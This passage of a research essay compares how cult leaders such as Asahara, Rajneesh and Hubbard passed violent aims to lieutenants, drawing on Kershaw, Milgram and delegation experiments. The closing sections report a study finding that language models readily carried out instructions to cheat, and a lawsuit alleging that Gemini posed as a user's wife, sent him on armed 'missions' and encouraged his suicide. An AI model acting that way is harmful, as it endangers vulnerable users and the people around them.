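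| Tomomitsu Niimi | Home Affairs | Took part in the same killing and in planning the murder of a lawyer |
| Yoshihiro Inoue | Intelligence | Helped plan the subway attack, then testified against Asahara |
| Kiyohide Hayakawa | Construction | Took part in the first killing and led the planning of the lawyer's murder |
| Seiichi Endo | Health and Welfare | Ran the biological weapons programme |

Most of these men had given up promising careers. Murai, a physicist in Kobe Steel's research department, resigned to join Aum soon after honeymooning in Nepal with his wife. Hayakawa had planned golf courses and housing for a construction company, and became Aum's purchasing agent. Endo left his doctoral studies at Kyoto University. Niimi quit a food company in 1986 after Asahara pressed him to become a live-in disciple, according to a death-sentence judgment from Courts of Japan that omits names but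 matches his biography.

Ministers also held spiritual ranks, which Asahara awarded for harsh religious practice. He alone counted as fully enlightened, at least two ranks above everyone else. Murai was one of five disciples in the highest grade, along with Asahara's wife, lover and third daughter. Hayakawa, Niimi and Endo were in the grade below. Aum had far more ranks and titles than Weber's pure type of charismatic staff, but Asahara awarded them himself, mostly for devotion.

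The official hierarchy was also a poor guide to who committed crimes. Hisako Ishii was formally second to Asahara, but the men kept her out of what they called dirty work, probably because she was a woman. Bleek counts roughly a dozen inner-circle members who personally carried out murders and attacks. Ordinary members worked in the weapons buildings, often without knowing what the buildings were for.

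### Killing as a favour to the victim

Aum's early sermons forbade killing. But Asahara taught that physical suffering could clear away bad karma, and in 1988 he applied this to his wife, who had refused to join. He hit her fifty times with a stick and shut her alone in the dark for seven weeks. She gave in, rose to the top rank, and later said he had been right to force her.

That September a member called Terayuki Majima died by accident during religious training, while Aum was preparing to apply for legal status as a religion. Asahara called his senior disciples together, told them publicity would slow the movement, and asked for their opinions. His wife suggested keeping the death quiet if nobody could find out. Hisako Ishii and Hayakawa agreed, and nobody objected. Murai, Hayakawa and another disciple then burned the body.

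Majima's friend Shuji Taguchi knew about the cover-up and wanted to leave. In February 1989 Asahara had him tied up and sent five men to find out if he had changed his mind. When they reported that he had not, Asahara told them to kill him. Murai, Niimi and Hayakawa, who became ministers years later, were among the five who strangled him.

Two months later, in a sermon on 7 April 1989, Asahara gave the doctrine that justified this. He expanded on *poa*, a term for transferring a soul to a better rebirth. He said that some people were piling up so much bad karma that they were heading for hell, and that an enlightened person could rightly kill them to spare them something worse. By this reasoning the killing benefited the victim, and only an enlightened person could judge when it was needed, so a disciple who doubted an order had no standing to object.

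In the autumn of 1989 the lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto, who represented members' families, discovered that Aum had lied about a university's tests on Asahara's blood. After Sakamoto had a hostile meeting with Aum's representatives, Asahara told Murai, Hayakawa, Niimi and three others that they had no choice but to *poa* him. They began planning a murder, though an outsider could have taken the remark for a prayer. Asahara's words were very close to an explicit order, but he left the method to them.

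On 4 November they killed Sakamoto, his wife and their one-year-old son. They had planned to ambush him on his way home from work, but he was home for a public holiday, and they thought they had to kill the whole family to avoid discovery. According to WWRN, the court found that Asahara had ordered the murders. Asahara was pleased when they came back, and assured them that the family would be reborn in a higher world. A few days later he gathered them again, and an aide read out the criminal law and its death penalty, but nobody mentioned Sakamoto.

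According to one account that Danzig and colleagues cite, some of the planners were eager to take part because they saw it as a way to prove their loyalty and rise in the movement. Disciples in Aum already earned rank by enduring things that other people would refuse, such as fasting and isolation. Killing a stranger could also show that a disciple had overcome his own wishes.

Aum gave religious treatment to members who had trouble afterwards. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor who had become a full-time disciple only about two months before the murders, grew nervous and depressed. Murai told Asahara, who had Nakagawa locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where videos of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Twenty years later, Nakagawa told the interviewers that this treatment had built his trust in Asahara. When they asked whether later violence had troubled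 him, he said, "Unfortunately, no."

Asahara also used groups for crimes that one man could have committed. Toshihiro Ouchi, one of Taguchi's killers, testified that members of such a group watched one another and were reluctant to go against the group. Each assumed that somebody else would speak up if they were doing something wrong.

### From the car to the trains

Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990, and all lost. He received 1,783 votes out of about half a million. He had told one disciple beforehand that a defeat would be a sign from God to go ahead with destruction, and he soon ordered Murai, Hayakawa, Niimi and Endo to obtain a biological weapon. In June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto and killed seven people. The court later found that Asahara had wanted to murder a judge hearing a civil case against Aum.

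By March 1995 Aum had good reason to expect police raids. On 28 February members had abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, a 68-year-old notary clerk, from a Tokyo street to make him say where his sister was hiding from the group, and he died while they held him. On 18 March Asahara discussed the expected raids in his limousine with several disciples, including Murai and Inoue. The Japan Times' *Tokyo subway gas attack* (2004) reported the court's finding that they plotted the subway attack there and thought it would thwart the raids.

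The planners had two days. They put together five pairs, each with one man to release the sarin and one to drive him. The trains they chose all stopped at Kasumigaseki, the station for Japan's main government offices. An appeal judgment from Courts of Japan in one driver's case, which replaces names with letters, lists sixteen conspirators, including Asahara and the driver. If ten of them made up the pairs, about six planned the attack or supplied the sarin.

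The teams came from more than one ministry. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor who headed the Ministry of Healing, released sarin on one train. Kenichi Hirose, a physicist who had once worked under Endo on biological weapons, released it on another. According to the Courts of Japan judgment on his appeal, one of the drivers was vice-minister of Home Affairs under Niimi. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum usually filled secret jobs by choosing whoever seemed most suitable from its list of trusted believers, and the choice of a doctor fits that pattern.

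Scientology's Guardian's Office took thirty months to carry out Jane Kember's order to get the Interpol files, because her staff kept putting it off. Aum, by contrast, had members who had already killed and would not ask for time to think. But Danzig and colleagues think that Aum attacked before it was ready because it expected to be raided, and that a properly prepared attack would have killed many more people.

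### Were the disciples out of control?

Asahara's lawyers argued that he was too frail to control his disciples and that they had waged the campaign themselves, according to The Independent. The lawyers also claimed that he was no longer in command when the attack took place, according to a CNN report reposted by CESNUR, a centre that studies new religions. The Church of Scientology of Toronto had similarly blamed "renegade members", but Asahara's lawyers blamed his closest deputies, above all Murai.

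Asahara made the accusation himself on 24 April 1997, in a hard-to-follow statement that mixed English and Japanese. According to The Japan Times' *Asahara denies guilt in gas attack 16 other cases* (1997), he said that he had ordered a stop to the attack but "was defeated" by his disciples, meaning Inoue and Murai. This claim was risky because it meant that he had known about the attack in advance and that his disciples had not hidden it from him. He gave no coherent testimony about when he issued the order or why two men who called him their guru would have ignored it.

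Murai could not reply, because an attacker had stabbed him to death in April 1995. Some evidence suggests that he was more than a messenger. When Asahara once asked his disciples what the strongest poison was, Murai had the answer. He also supplied the equipment for the planned killing of Sakamoto, and he could overrule the chemists. He may well have suggested using sarin on the subway. But because he was dead, Asahara could easily blame him, and so could any surviving disciple who wanted to make his own part look smaller.

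The Independent describes the testimony of Hayashi and Inoue as decisive for the prosecution. Inoue had been in the car and could testify to what he heard Asahara say. Hayashi had not been there, so he knew about the decision only through other disciples, although he could describe the assignment and how Aum normally worked. Both had taken part in the attack and faced a possible death sentence, so it was in their interest to show that Asahara had been in charge. Inoue had a further reason to do so, since Asahara was accusing him of leading the mutiny.

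Other disciples' accounts changed or conflicted with the verdicts. The vice-minister who drove one of the attackers denied at his first trial that he had intended to kill anyone or joined a conspiracy. On appeal his lawyers argued only that he had foreseen deaths as possible but not certain, and the judges rejected this too. Another court found that Hirose and a second attacker, Toru Toyoda, had conspired with Asahara, and sentenced both to death. According to a news report reposted by CESNUR, they admitted the attack but disputed the finding of conspiracy. An attacker who got his instructions from another disciple could know that the order was supposed to come from Asahara without having made any agreement with him.

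The prosecution's case was stronger because it did not depend only on what happened in the car. In February 2004 Judge Shoji Ogawa found Asahara guilty on all 13 charges, which covered 27 deaths over six years, and sentenced him to hang. Several crimes followed the same pattern as the meeting about Majima's body. In January 1994 two former members broke into an Aum building to rescue a patient. According to a judgment against one of Asahara's officers (Courts of Japan, 2002), Asahara said in his private room that there was no choice but to kill the intruders, then asked the officers present what they thought. They agreed, and one of the intruders, Kotaro Ochida, died that night.

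These consultations gave disciples a share in the decision, but Asahara had already said what he wanted. Nothing in the cases, which date from 1989 to 1994, suggests that his deputies ignored him. He may have lost control in the last few months, but the defence's only evidence for this was his own confused statement. According to The Japan Times' chronology, Aum admitted his involvement in January 2000. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then the group had strong reasons to distance itself from him.

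The verdict adds little to the evidence, since Japanese courts convict 99 percent of defendants, according to CNN. The evidence is still good enough to reject the claim that the disciples were out of control. It is harder to say whether Asahara gave an explicit order or approved Murai's proposal, because both could have happened within a few minutes in the same car. The difference hardly affects his guilt, but it matters for understanding where the idea came from.

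### How guru and disciples influenced each other

Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who wrote *Destroying the World to Save It* about Aum, argued that guru and disciples fed each other's ambitions. On this view, Asahara and Murai each made the other more extreme, so neither can be singled out as the driving force. Danzig and colleagues call Lifton's book thoughtful but say it contains little new information, and they rate the book by Ian Reader, a scholar of religion, as the most reliable published source.

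Their own report contains several examples that support Lifton. Endo proposed that new members drink Asahara's blood, for a fee of several thousand dollars. Murai invented a headset that was supposed to tune the wearer's brain waves to the guru's. Both ideas raised Asahara's standing as the only source of spiritual power, which made his approval more valuable to his disciples. Asahara wanted weapons that could end the world, and scientists around him told him they could build them.

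But Asahara had far more influence over his disciples than they had over him, and could even lock Nakagawa in a cell. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the main participants in the weapons work mostly did as they were told. The disciples' suggestions probably affected what Asahara thought was possible more than what he wanted.

The sociologist Dawson (2009), in *The Study of New Religious Movements and the Process of Radicalization*, emphasises the pressure on charismatic leaders. Like Weber, he thinks they have to keep achieving successes, and he adds that they can become more extreme when they fail. Asahara's election defeat fits this well, since he had promised victory and was widely ridiculed when he lost. But the start of the violence doesn't fit, because Aum killed Taguchi and the Sakamoto family before the election, while it was growing quickly.

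The trial settled little of this. *The guru's role in murder* (2004), a Japan Times Weekly editorial published a week after the verdict, criticized the court for barely explaining why Asahara and his top disciples committed the crimes. Asahara never gave an explanation himself before Japan executed him in 2018.

### What devotion and secrecy did to the work

Danzig and colleagues were more interested in how Aum worked than in who was guilty. Between 2008 and 2012 they held 25 interviews, 20 of them with either Nakagawa, who had become Asahara's physician, or Masami Tsuchiya, Aum's best chemist. Prison rules limited each session to an hour and banned recording. Endo was unwilling to talk, so most of the report's account of his management comes from colleagues, at least one of whom had a grievance.

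The interviewers also knew that prisoners might say they had only followed orders. They trusted these men anyway because their court cases had ended long ago, they often admitted their own responsibility, and what they said about orders matched more objective accounts.

Aum's hierarchy let Asahara start projects easily. Disciples took his orders as the will of God even when the orders made no sense to them, and he could assign money and about a hundred workers to a weapons plant without anyone asking what it was for. The same obedience made mistakes hard to correct. Asahara demanded quick results, and senior disciples set production targets that nobody could meet. The rush led to bad workmanship and a serious accident in July 1994, and the plant shut down that December.

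Secrecy kept Aum from advertising for specialists, so it had to choose from people who already knew its secrets. Endo's programme worked with bacteria, but he had studied viruses and knew bacteria mainly from theory. He owed his position largely to his religious standing and his success in raising money, and he kept it even though his programme, so far as is known, never made anyone ill.

Tsuchiya, by contrast, knew more chemistry than the people above him, but they saw him as a quiet junior who supplied technical skill. In April 1994 he protested to Murai that the group had chosen an inferior method over his own, and Murai scolded him severely. Tsuchiya said that the two men who favoured the other method "knew nothing about chemistry". One of them was Nakagawa, the report's other main source, so this is partly a quarrel between witnesses. Still, rank plausibly decided the matter, since Murai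 had no outside expert to ask.

Secrecy also made failure hard to diagnose. When an attack with Endo's product hurt nobody, Endo blamed the equipment and others blamed the product. Each explanation protected the person who gave it, and getting a second opinion would have meant telling somebody else about the programme. Asahara knew that the attacks had failed, but no subordinate could safely tell him that he had put the wrong man in charge. According to Bleek, he concluded instead that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

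## How a leader's wish becomes an operation

Rajneesh, Hubbard, Dederich and Asahara all left the practical work to others, but their followers learned what the leaders wanted in very different ways. The table gives the degree of authorisation that the evidence best supports for each group.

| Group | Channel to the leader | Form of instruction | Degree of authorisation | Records kept | What exposed it |
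|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshpuram | Sheela, in private meetings | Sheela's spoken orders, and one tape of Rajneesh | A hint or general approval of violence; little evidence on particular attacks | Wiretap recordings and the tape | Sheela's flight, Rajneesh's accusations, members' confessions |
| Guardian's Office | Mary Sue Hubbard | Written orders with numbered targets | Explicit orders from Kember, approval by Mary Sue Hubbard; L. Ron Hubbard's part unproved | Orders, initialled memos, reports | A suspicious librarian, Meisner's surrender, an FBI search |
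| Synanon | Broadcasts open to all members | Taped threats that named no attacker | At least a hint; Dederich's conviction implies more | A large tape archive and a car log | A neighbour who wrote down a number plate |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Senior disciples who met Asahara in person | Spoken, often as a religious judgment | An explicit order or approval of a proposal | Sermons; the planning was oral | Testimony of disciples who took part |

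The evidence on authorisation is strongest where several people read or heard the same instruction, as Kember's staff and Asahara's senior disciples did. It is weakest at Rajneeshpuram, where one woman was the intermediary between the leader and everyone else. At Synanon, everybody could hear the leader's wishes, but no known witness heard anyone assign the job.

### Working towards the leader

Officials and party bosses in Nazi Germany kept taking more radical measures, often without clear direction from Hitler. The British historian Ian Kershaw (1993) argued in *Working Towards the Führer* that people anticipated what Hitler wanted and acted on it, confident that he would approve.

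He took the phrase from a speech that Werner Willikens, a state secretary responsible for agriculture, gave on 21 February 1934. The London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox* reports that the audience was agriculture officials from all over Germany, and gives the hard-to-translate German as "im Sinne des Führers ihm entgegenzuarbeiten". Willikens told them that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve, so everyone had a duty to work towards him along the lines he would wish. Anyone who guessed wrong would notice soon enough, but the rest could one day expect "the sudden legal confirmation" of what they had done.

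Hitler's working habits forced his subordinates to guess what he wanted. One adjutant recalled getting decisions on important matters from Hitler, who never asked to see the files. Hans Lammers, the head of the Reich Chancellery and the only link between Hitler and the government ministries, wrote to an adjutant on 21 October 1938 to beg for an audience because he had not been able to give Hitler a detailed report since 4 September. Although Lammers held a grander office than Sheela, he had much less access to his leader than she did to Rajneesh, whom she saw every evening.

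Kershaw argues that Hitler served three functions in this process. As "unifier", he stood for a vision vague enough for rival factions to share. As "activator", he gave party members, civil servants and doctors a cause in whose name they could pursue their own ambitions. As "enabler", he implicitly backed anyone whose actions seemed to further his aims, however cruel those actions were.

Arthur Greiser, who ran the Warthegau, a part of Poland that Germany had annexed, shows how the enabling worked. In May 1942 he recommended killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Other officials worried about secrecy and wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser answered that he did not think Hitler needed to be asked again, because at their last discussion Hitler had told him to proceed with the Jews according to his own judgment. He was treating permission to murder Jews as permission to murder sick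 Poles. Greiser also competed with Albert Forster, the party boss of neighbouring West Prussia, to be the first to report that his territory was completely German. Hitler had said only that he wanted this done within ten years, and the race was allegedly the opposite of what he intended.

Kershaw's account also includes actions that Hitler authorised himself, rather than ones his subordinates took in anticipation of his wishes. Goebbels instigated the pogrom of November 1938, but Hitler expressly approved it, which counts as approval of a proposal on the scale of authorisation. Hitler also gave written authorisation, in a few lines on his private headed paper, for the killing of more than 70,000 mentally ill and disabled people, which is close to an explicit order.

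One objection is that Hitler was less remote than this suggests. The historian Dieter Rebentisch showed that Hitler involved himself in civilian affairs far more than scholars once thought, and from the middle of the war he intervened in military matters at daily conferences. Kershaw accepts this but replies that in civilian matters Hitler usually intervened when prompted by a few favoured leaders, who had regular access to him and gave him one-sided information. If so, the inner circle influenced his decisions as well as how others carried them out.

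A more serious difficulty is that the phrase covers too much. Kershaw applies it, in an indirect sense, to people who denounced their neighbours to settle a score and to businessmen who slandered competitors. These people helped the regime whether or not they cared what Hitler wanted. Used this way, the phrase describes the effects of their actions but doesn't explain why they acted. Willikens's speech is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because he was urging his listeners to show initiative and complained that many people waited for orders. And since Hitler usually gave directives orally, an official who seems to have anticipated his wishes may have received an unwritten instruction.

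The idea fits Aum best of the four groups. Some of the disciples who planned the Sakamoto murder hoped it would raise their standing, and Endo and Murai brought Asahara proposals that flattered him. The idea fits the Guardian's Office badly, since its staff drafted no plan for eight months after Kember's order about Interpol.

At Rajneeshpuram most members had no way to compete for Rajneesh's approval directly. He heard about their work mainly through Sheela, so they had to anticipate her wishes instead. Langford's remark that he ran everything past "the moms" fits this. When a lieutenant is the only channel to the leader, followers can therefore end up working to please the lieutenant without noticing. Avalos believed until the day she left that she was working for Rajneesh, even while helping to poison his doctor.

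### Obedience, belief and trust

Kershaw's officials wanted to advance Hitler's cause or their own careers. A rival explanation is that people do terrible things mainly because someone in authority tells them to. Its best-known support comes from the American psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s asked volunteers to give another man electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks seemed to rise in 15-volt steps to 450 volts, but they were fake, and the man was working with Milgram. In the most famous version, the man complained about his heart and screamed to be let out, and 26 of 40 volunteers still went to 450 volts.

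Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his obedience experiment, and the share of volunteers who obeyed to the end ranged from 0 to 92.5 percent, with an average of about 43 percent, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. A general tendency to obey does not explain such a wide range, though Milgram thought that people facing an authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible.

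In 2012 the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith proposed that Milgram's volunteers continued when they identified with the experimenter and his science, and stopped when they identified with the learner. Their paper's title, *Working Toward the Experimenter*, echoes Kershaw's. The Association for Psychological Science's *Social Identification, Not Obedience, Might Motivate Unspeakable Acts* describes their test. They gave 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year students who had not yet studied Milgram short descriptions of 15 versions of the experiment, and asked them to judge how far each version would lead a volunteer to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Milgram's volunteers had obeyed much more often in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and less where they expected more identification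 with the learner.

Milgram never measured identification, and the raters who estimated it never met a volunteer. The study is also smaller than its number of raters suggests, because it compares their estimates with results from only 15 versions of Milgram's experiment. Haslam, Reicher and Millard acknowledged in a later paper, *Shock Treatment* (2015), that such evidence was limited by its reliance on estimates made long afterwards. They restaged five versions with 14 professional actors, who played volunteers but did not know what the experiment would involve. The actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner tended to go further, although the sample was very small.

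The Polish psychologists Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point to an awkward result in the 2012 study. Its expert raters expected volunteers in the most cited version of Milgram's experiment to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. The theory therefore implies that most volunteers should have refused, but well over half obeyed fully. This is evidence against a simple rule that people always side with whomever they identify with more. It is weaker evidence against the broader finding, because obedience could still rise with identification with the experimenter across all 15 versions.

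The two camps also disagree about orders. When a volunteer hesitated, Milgram's experimenter had four set replies, starting with "Please continue". Only the fourth, which told the volunteer he had no other choice, was clearly an order, and nearly everyone who heard it refused to go on. Haslam and colleagues think an order breaks the sense of shared enterprise that a request or justification preserves. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from an authority can be an implicit command, and that the fourth reply failed because the experimenter had promised volunteers they could leave.

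Sheela's circle seems to have understood the value of a shared enterprise. Su asked members who was in and who was out, so that everyone would know Sheela was not forcing them. Asahara instead told his disciples that they had no choice but to kill Sakamoto, and they began planning the murder. Very similar wording had led Milgram's volunteers to quit, but they had met the experimenter that day and could go home. Asahara's disciples had given him their money and careers, and some had already killed for him.

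Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 secretly recorded interviews with Milgram's volunteers from immediately after the experiment, 46 of them with people who had gone up to the maximum shock. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that 72 percent of this obedient group said at least once that the learner had not really come to harm. Just under 60 percent said they were following instructions, and fewer than 25 percent mentioned the importance of the experiment. Some of them were probably making excuses, but they spoke before Milgram praised them for serving science.

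Haslam and Reicher replied that trust in the experimenter comes from identifying with him, so the interviews need not contradict their theory. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both commitment to science and confidence that nobody was getting hurt would count in its favour. In *Multiple compliant processes*, Hollander and Turowetz (2018) concluded that identification is one of several explanations, which seems right.

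Newer experiments also gave mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) asked people online to pick a negative word for each of 30 groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family in a park. In the first study, of 198 postgraduates, those who thought they were helping neuroscience completed about 23 trials on average, compared with 18 for those who thought they were helping social science. A second study found the same effect. A third, with 382 people, did not, and the researchers suggest this was because the pandemic had raised the prestige of social science. Insulting people in a photograph is also far less serious than poisoning a restaurant's food, so the findings may not apply to crimes of that kind.

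The interviews may be the most useful part of this literature for understanding religious groups. One obedient volunteer told the experimenter that if it had been that serious, "you woulda stopped me." He was relying on the experimenter to judge whether the act was harmful. Asahara asked for the same reliance when he taught *poa*. The teaching made him the judge of whether a killing helped the victim, so a disciple who accepted it could kill someone while still caring about him.

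Reluctance to confront someone face to face probably matters too. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of the different versions of Milgram's experiment, which found that on average about 55 percent of volunteers continued to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with about 11 percent when it did not. Asahara often asked for opinions in a small room after he had said what he wanted, so anyone who disagreed would have had to contradict him in front of the others.

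### Delegation and blame

A leader who leaves the method to someone else may also find it easier to want the result. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), by the economists John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, reports three laboratory experiments on this. Some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a stranger, while others hired an agent to decide for them. The strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who hired agents never had to ask them to be selfish, because they could choose agents who kept more of the money for them, and the agents knew they were competing for the work.

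In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher studied who gets blamed when one person delegates an unfair choice to another. In each group of four, one person could choose between a fair split, with 5 points for everybody, and an unfair one, with 9 points each for himself and a second person and 1 point each for the two recipients. He could also let the second person choose. A recipient could then pay to punish them. When the first person chose the unfair split himself, recipients punished mainly him. When he delegated and the second person chose it, recipients directed most of the punishment at the second person, although the first had gained just as much. People were also more willing to delegate when they could be punished.

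The participants in these experiments were strangers playing for small sums. Still, Kember's note to Heldt, "I leave you to work out how", has the same structure, because Kember would get the Interpol files while someone else would have to decide to break the law.

Vague instructions can have this effect even when the agent is a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so that anyone could earn more by lying (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75 percent were when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they could only set a general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, honesty fell to between 12 and 16 percent. People who set a goal can avoid thinking about how the machine will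 reach it, which is harder when they have to write the rule for cheating themselves.

In further experiments, people gave written instructions to human agents or language models, and the models were far more likely to carry out instructions to cheat fully. A human lieutenant can object, as four people did when Su asked who would help to kill Turner. Any leader who relies on lieutenants to carry out plans is vulnerable to such refusals.

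Followers can pass responsibility up as well as down, but Milgram's volunteers passed less of it up than the theory of the agentic state predicts. When he asked them afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, those who had obeyed fully gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves, according to Grzyb and Dolinski. They may have felt differently while they were pressing the switches.

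Delegation helped some of the leaders in court more than others. American prosecutors never charged L. Ron Hubbard over the Guardian's Office thefts, and Dederich got probation while the two men who delivered the snake got a year in jail. Delegation did not help Asahara, because several of the people he had delegated to were alive and willing to testify.

### Why covert groups keep records

A leader who wants deniability should leave no trace of his instructions, but he also needs to know what his followers are doing if he wants to control them. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro calls this problem *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). He argues that leaders of covert groups cannot assume that their operatives share their aims exactly. Some steal, some avoid risk, and some are more violent than is useful. To manage them, leaders ask for reports, receipts and plans, all of which help the police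 if found. Asking for less makes the group safer but gives leaders less control over it.

Scientology's Guardian's Office closely fits this pattern. Hermann's written proof that he was running an agent at the IRS let distant superiors check his work, and it later helped prosecutors. Keeping fewer records would have been safer, but Kember might then have lost track of orders that took as long to carry out as the one about Interpol.

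Shapiro's argument explains the tapes at Synanon less well. Staff recorded Dederich because they considered his talk teaching and wanted every member to hear it. They kept the archive out of reverence and habit, and realized it was evidence only when the lawsuits came. Sheela taped Rajneesh to persuade members who did not want to kill anyone. A lieutenant whose followers doubt her needs proof of the leader's approval, and any proof that convinces them might also convince a jury.

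Asahara relied much less on paper. He met the killers himself, used men who had already committed crimes together, and sent them out in groups whose members watched one another. This kept incriminating documents to a minimum, but every extra participant was a possible witness. Shapiro's dilemma is probably milder for charismatic leaders than for most terrorist commanders, since devoted followers need less checking. They still face it, though, because they can't judge the quality of followers' work by their devotion.

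### The circle's hold over the leader

A charismatic leader also needs things from his lieutenants. The sociologist Roy Wallis argued this in *The Social Construction of Charisma* (1982), a study of David Berg, who founded the Children of God. Wallis saw charisma as the product of an exchange. The people closest to Berg confirmed his belief that he was extraordinary, and in return he gave them a share in his importance. Each side could therefore withhold something the other wanted.

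The exchange gives lieutenants the most power when the leader's claims depend on their work. Walliss describes the Order of the Solar Temple, most of whose known victims died in murder-suicides in Switzerland and Quebec in 1994. One of its leaders, Joseph Di Mambro, claimed to be in contact with "ascended masters", who seemed to appear during rituals along with the Holy Grail. The effects came from lights, sound, slides and home-made props, and anyone who helped produce them could have ruined him by exposing the staging.

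Asahara needed his followers for a more ordinary task, recruitment. He had said that Aum could avert a nuclear war only if, by 1993, it had 30,000 renunciates, members who gave up the world to live in its communities. Walliss reports that by 1990 Aum had fewer than two percent of that number. Asahara could blame the Japanese public, but he had made his standing as a prophet depend on how well other people recruited.

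Growth creates a further risk for the leader. In *Dilemmas of Charismatic Leadership* (1979), a paper on Peoples Temple written within months of the deaths, the sociologist Doyle Paul Johnson argues that a leader who can no longer keep close ties with every member has to delegate to trusted associates. If the associates do the job well, some members may become loyal to them instead. Johnson cites the German sociologist Georg Simmel's observation that absolute rule goes more naturally with keeping all subordinates equal than with ranking them.

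The groups handled this risk differently. Asahara had many ranks but awarded them all himself. Dederich could speak to every member over the wire. Rajneesh kept silent in public, which left Sheela with most of the members' attention. When he started talking again in July 1985, she lost her position within about two months. He could have ended her monopoly at any time, so her power over him depended on his wanting to stay silent or not knowing how she was using his silence.

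Maaga goes furthest in this direction, claiming that the women of the leadership circle took over from Jones in Guyana, perhaps even in deciding on the deaths. Johnson gives the more usual view that Jones ordered his followers to drink the poison, and traces that decision to steps Jones had taken earlier to protect his position. But Johnson admits that no one knew much in 1979 about relations inside the group, so his account does not refute Maaga's.

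Better evidence against her comes from a tape of the final meeting, which the FBI recovered at Jonestown. On it, Jones tells residents that they should die and argues with Christine Miller, a member who wanted to look for another way out. Others in the crowd take his side. He was coherent enough to answer her, and nobody spoke in his place. Carolyn Layton and others may have prepared the plan and the poison, and he might not have been able to carry it out without them, but Jones himself still had to persuade nine hundred people.

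Maaga is more convincing when she objects to treating the women as mere instruments of Jones. Her argument works better as an account of how much he depended on them than as a claim that they had replaced him.

### Orders, overreach and deniability

When nobody can find an order, the lieutenant may have acted without permission, or the leader may have hidden his permission. The leader's later actions can help tell these cases apart, although a leader may welcome an act he never expected. Asahara was pleased with the men who killed the Sakamoto family. Kember approved awards for the staff who processed stolen tax papers. Rajneesh denounced Sheela, but only after she had left and the police were closing in.

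Some acts went beyond any order we have evidence of. The clearest examples are the attacks on Rajneesh's household, especially the stabbing of his doctor, which served Sheela's interests, not Rajneesh's. Raymond's choice of Wolfe as an agent at the IRS is a milder case, because Kember soon ordered what Raymond had already arranged.

In the case of the Guardian's Office thefts, by contrast, Scientology tried to make it look as if subordinates had acted alone, through the "renegade" defence and the Red Box programme, but Kember and Mary Sue Hubbard had both approved covert collection. Asahara likewise claimed that his disciples had defied him on the subway attack. His religious vocabulary had given him some cover, since *poa* could mean a prayer, but too many disciples knew what he meant by it.

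The present evidence cannot establish whether Rajneesh knew about the restaurant poisonings and the plot against Turner, whether L. Ron Hubbard asked for spies or only for information, or who, if anyone, sent the two men to Morantz's house. A full copy of the "Hitler tape", with Sheela's question on it, would help answer the question about Turner but might not cover the poisonings. Asahara authorised the subway attack, but he may have been agreeing to Murai's idea.

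## A single user acting on a chatbot's plan

Unlike the followers of Rajneesh, Hubbard, Dederich and Asahara, who worked together, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, worked alone. In September 2025, according to his family, he went armed to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to get a robot body for a chatbot persona he regarded as his wife. The persona ran on Gemini, Google's general-purpose chatbot. He died by suicide on 2 October. The following March his father, Joel Gavalas, sued Google, alleging that Gemini had sent Jonathan on violent "missions" and then encouraged him to kill himself.

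### What the logs show and what the family alleges

No trial has tested the family's claims. Joel Gavalas found the chat logs, which filled 2,000 printed pages, on his son's computer about two weeks after the death. The complaint quotes only passages that the father's lawyers chose. Jargon read transcripts for The Wall Street Journal, and her article, *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (2026), often makes clear which details come from the transcripts and which from the complaint.

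Gavalas had no documented history of mental illness. He ran his father's debt-relief business day to day and was estranged from his wife. In the transcripts, he tells Gemini about the marriage, gets sympathetic replies, and then discusses whether an AI could be sentient. He upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro and began talking to it aloud, telling it, "You're way too real." Its voice mode could respond to the emotion in his voice.

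Gemini's replies began to address Gavalas as "my king" and as its husband. Jargon reports that Gavalas chose the persona's name, Xia, whereas AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, which summarises the complaint, says the chatbot adopted it. Jargon is more likely to be right because she had seen transcripts. In late September Gavalas suddenly quit his job, and his father lost contact with him.

Accounts differ on when the missions took place. Jargon places them throughout September, but the complaint describes a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Four days would fit AI Law Wiki, which dates the missions between 29 September and 1 October.

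Gavalas's first mission was to intercept a truck supposedly carrying an expensive humanoid robot. The lawsuit alleges that Gemini guided him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses (Fortune, 2026). He told Gemini that he had gone to the facility with knives and that the truck never came. Only his phone's location data or a security camera could confirm that he went, since he may have misled Gemini.

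On 1 October, according to the lawsuit, Gemini told him to get a medical mannequin from the same facility and gave him a code for the door. When the code did not work, Gemini said the mission had been compromised and told him to withdraw.

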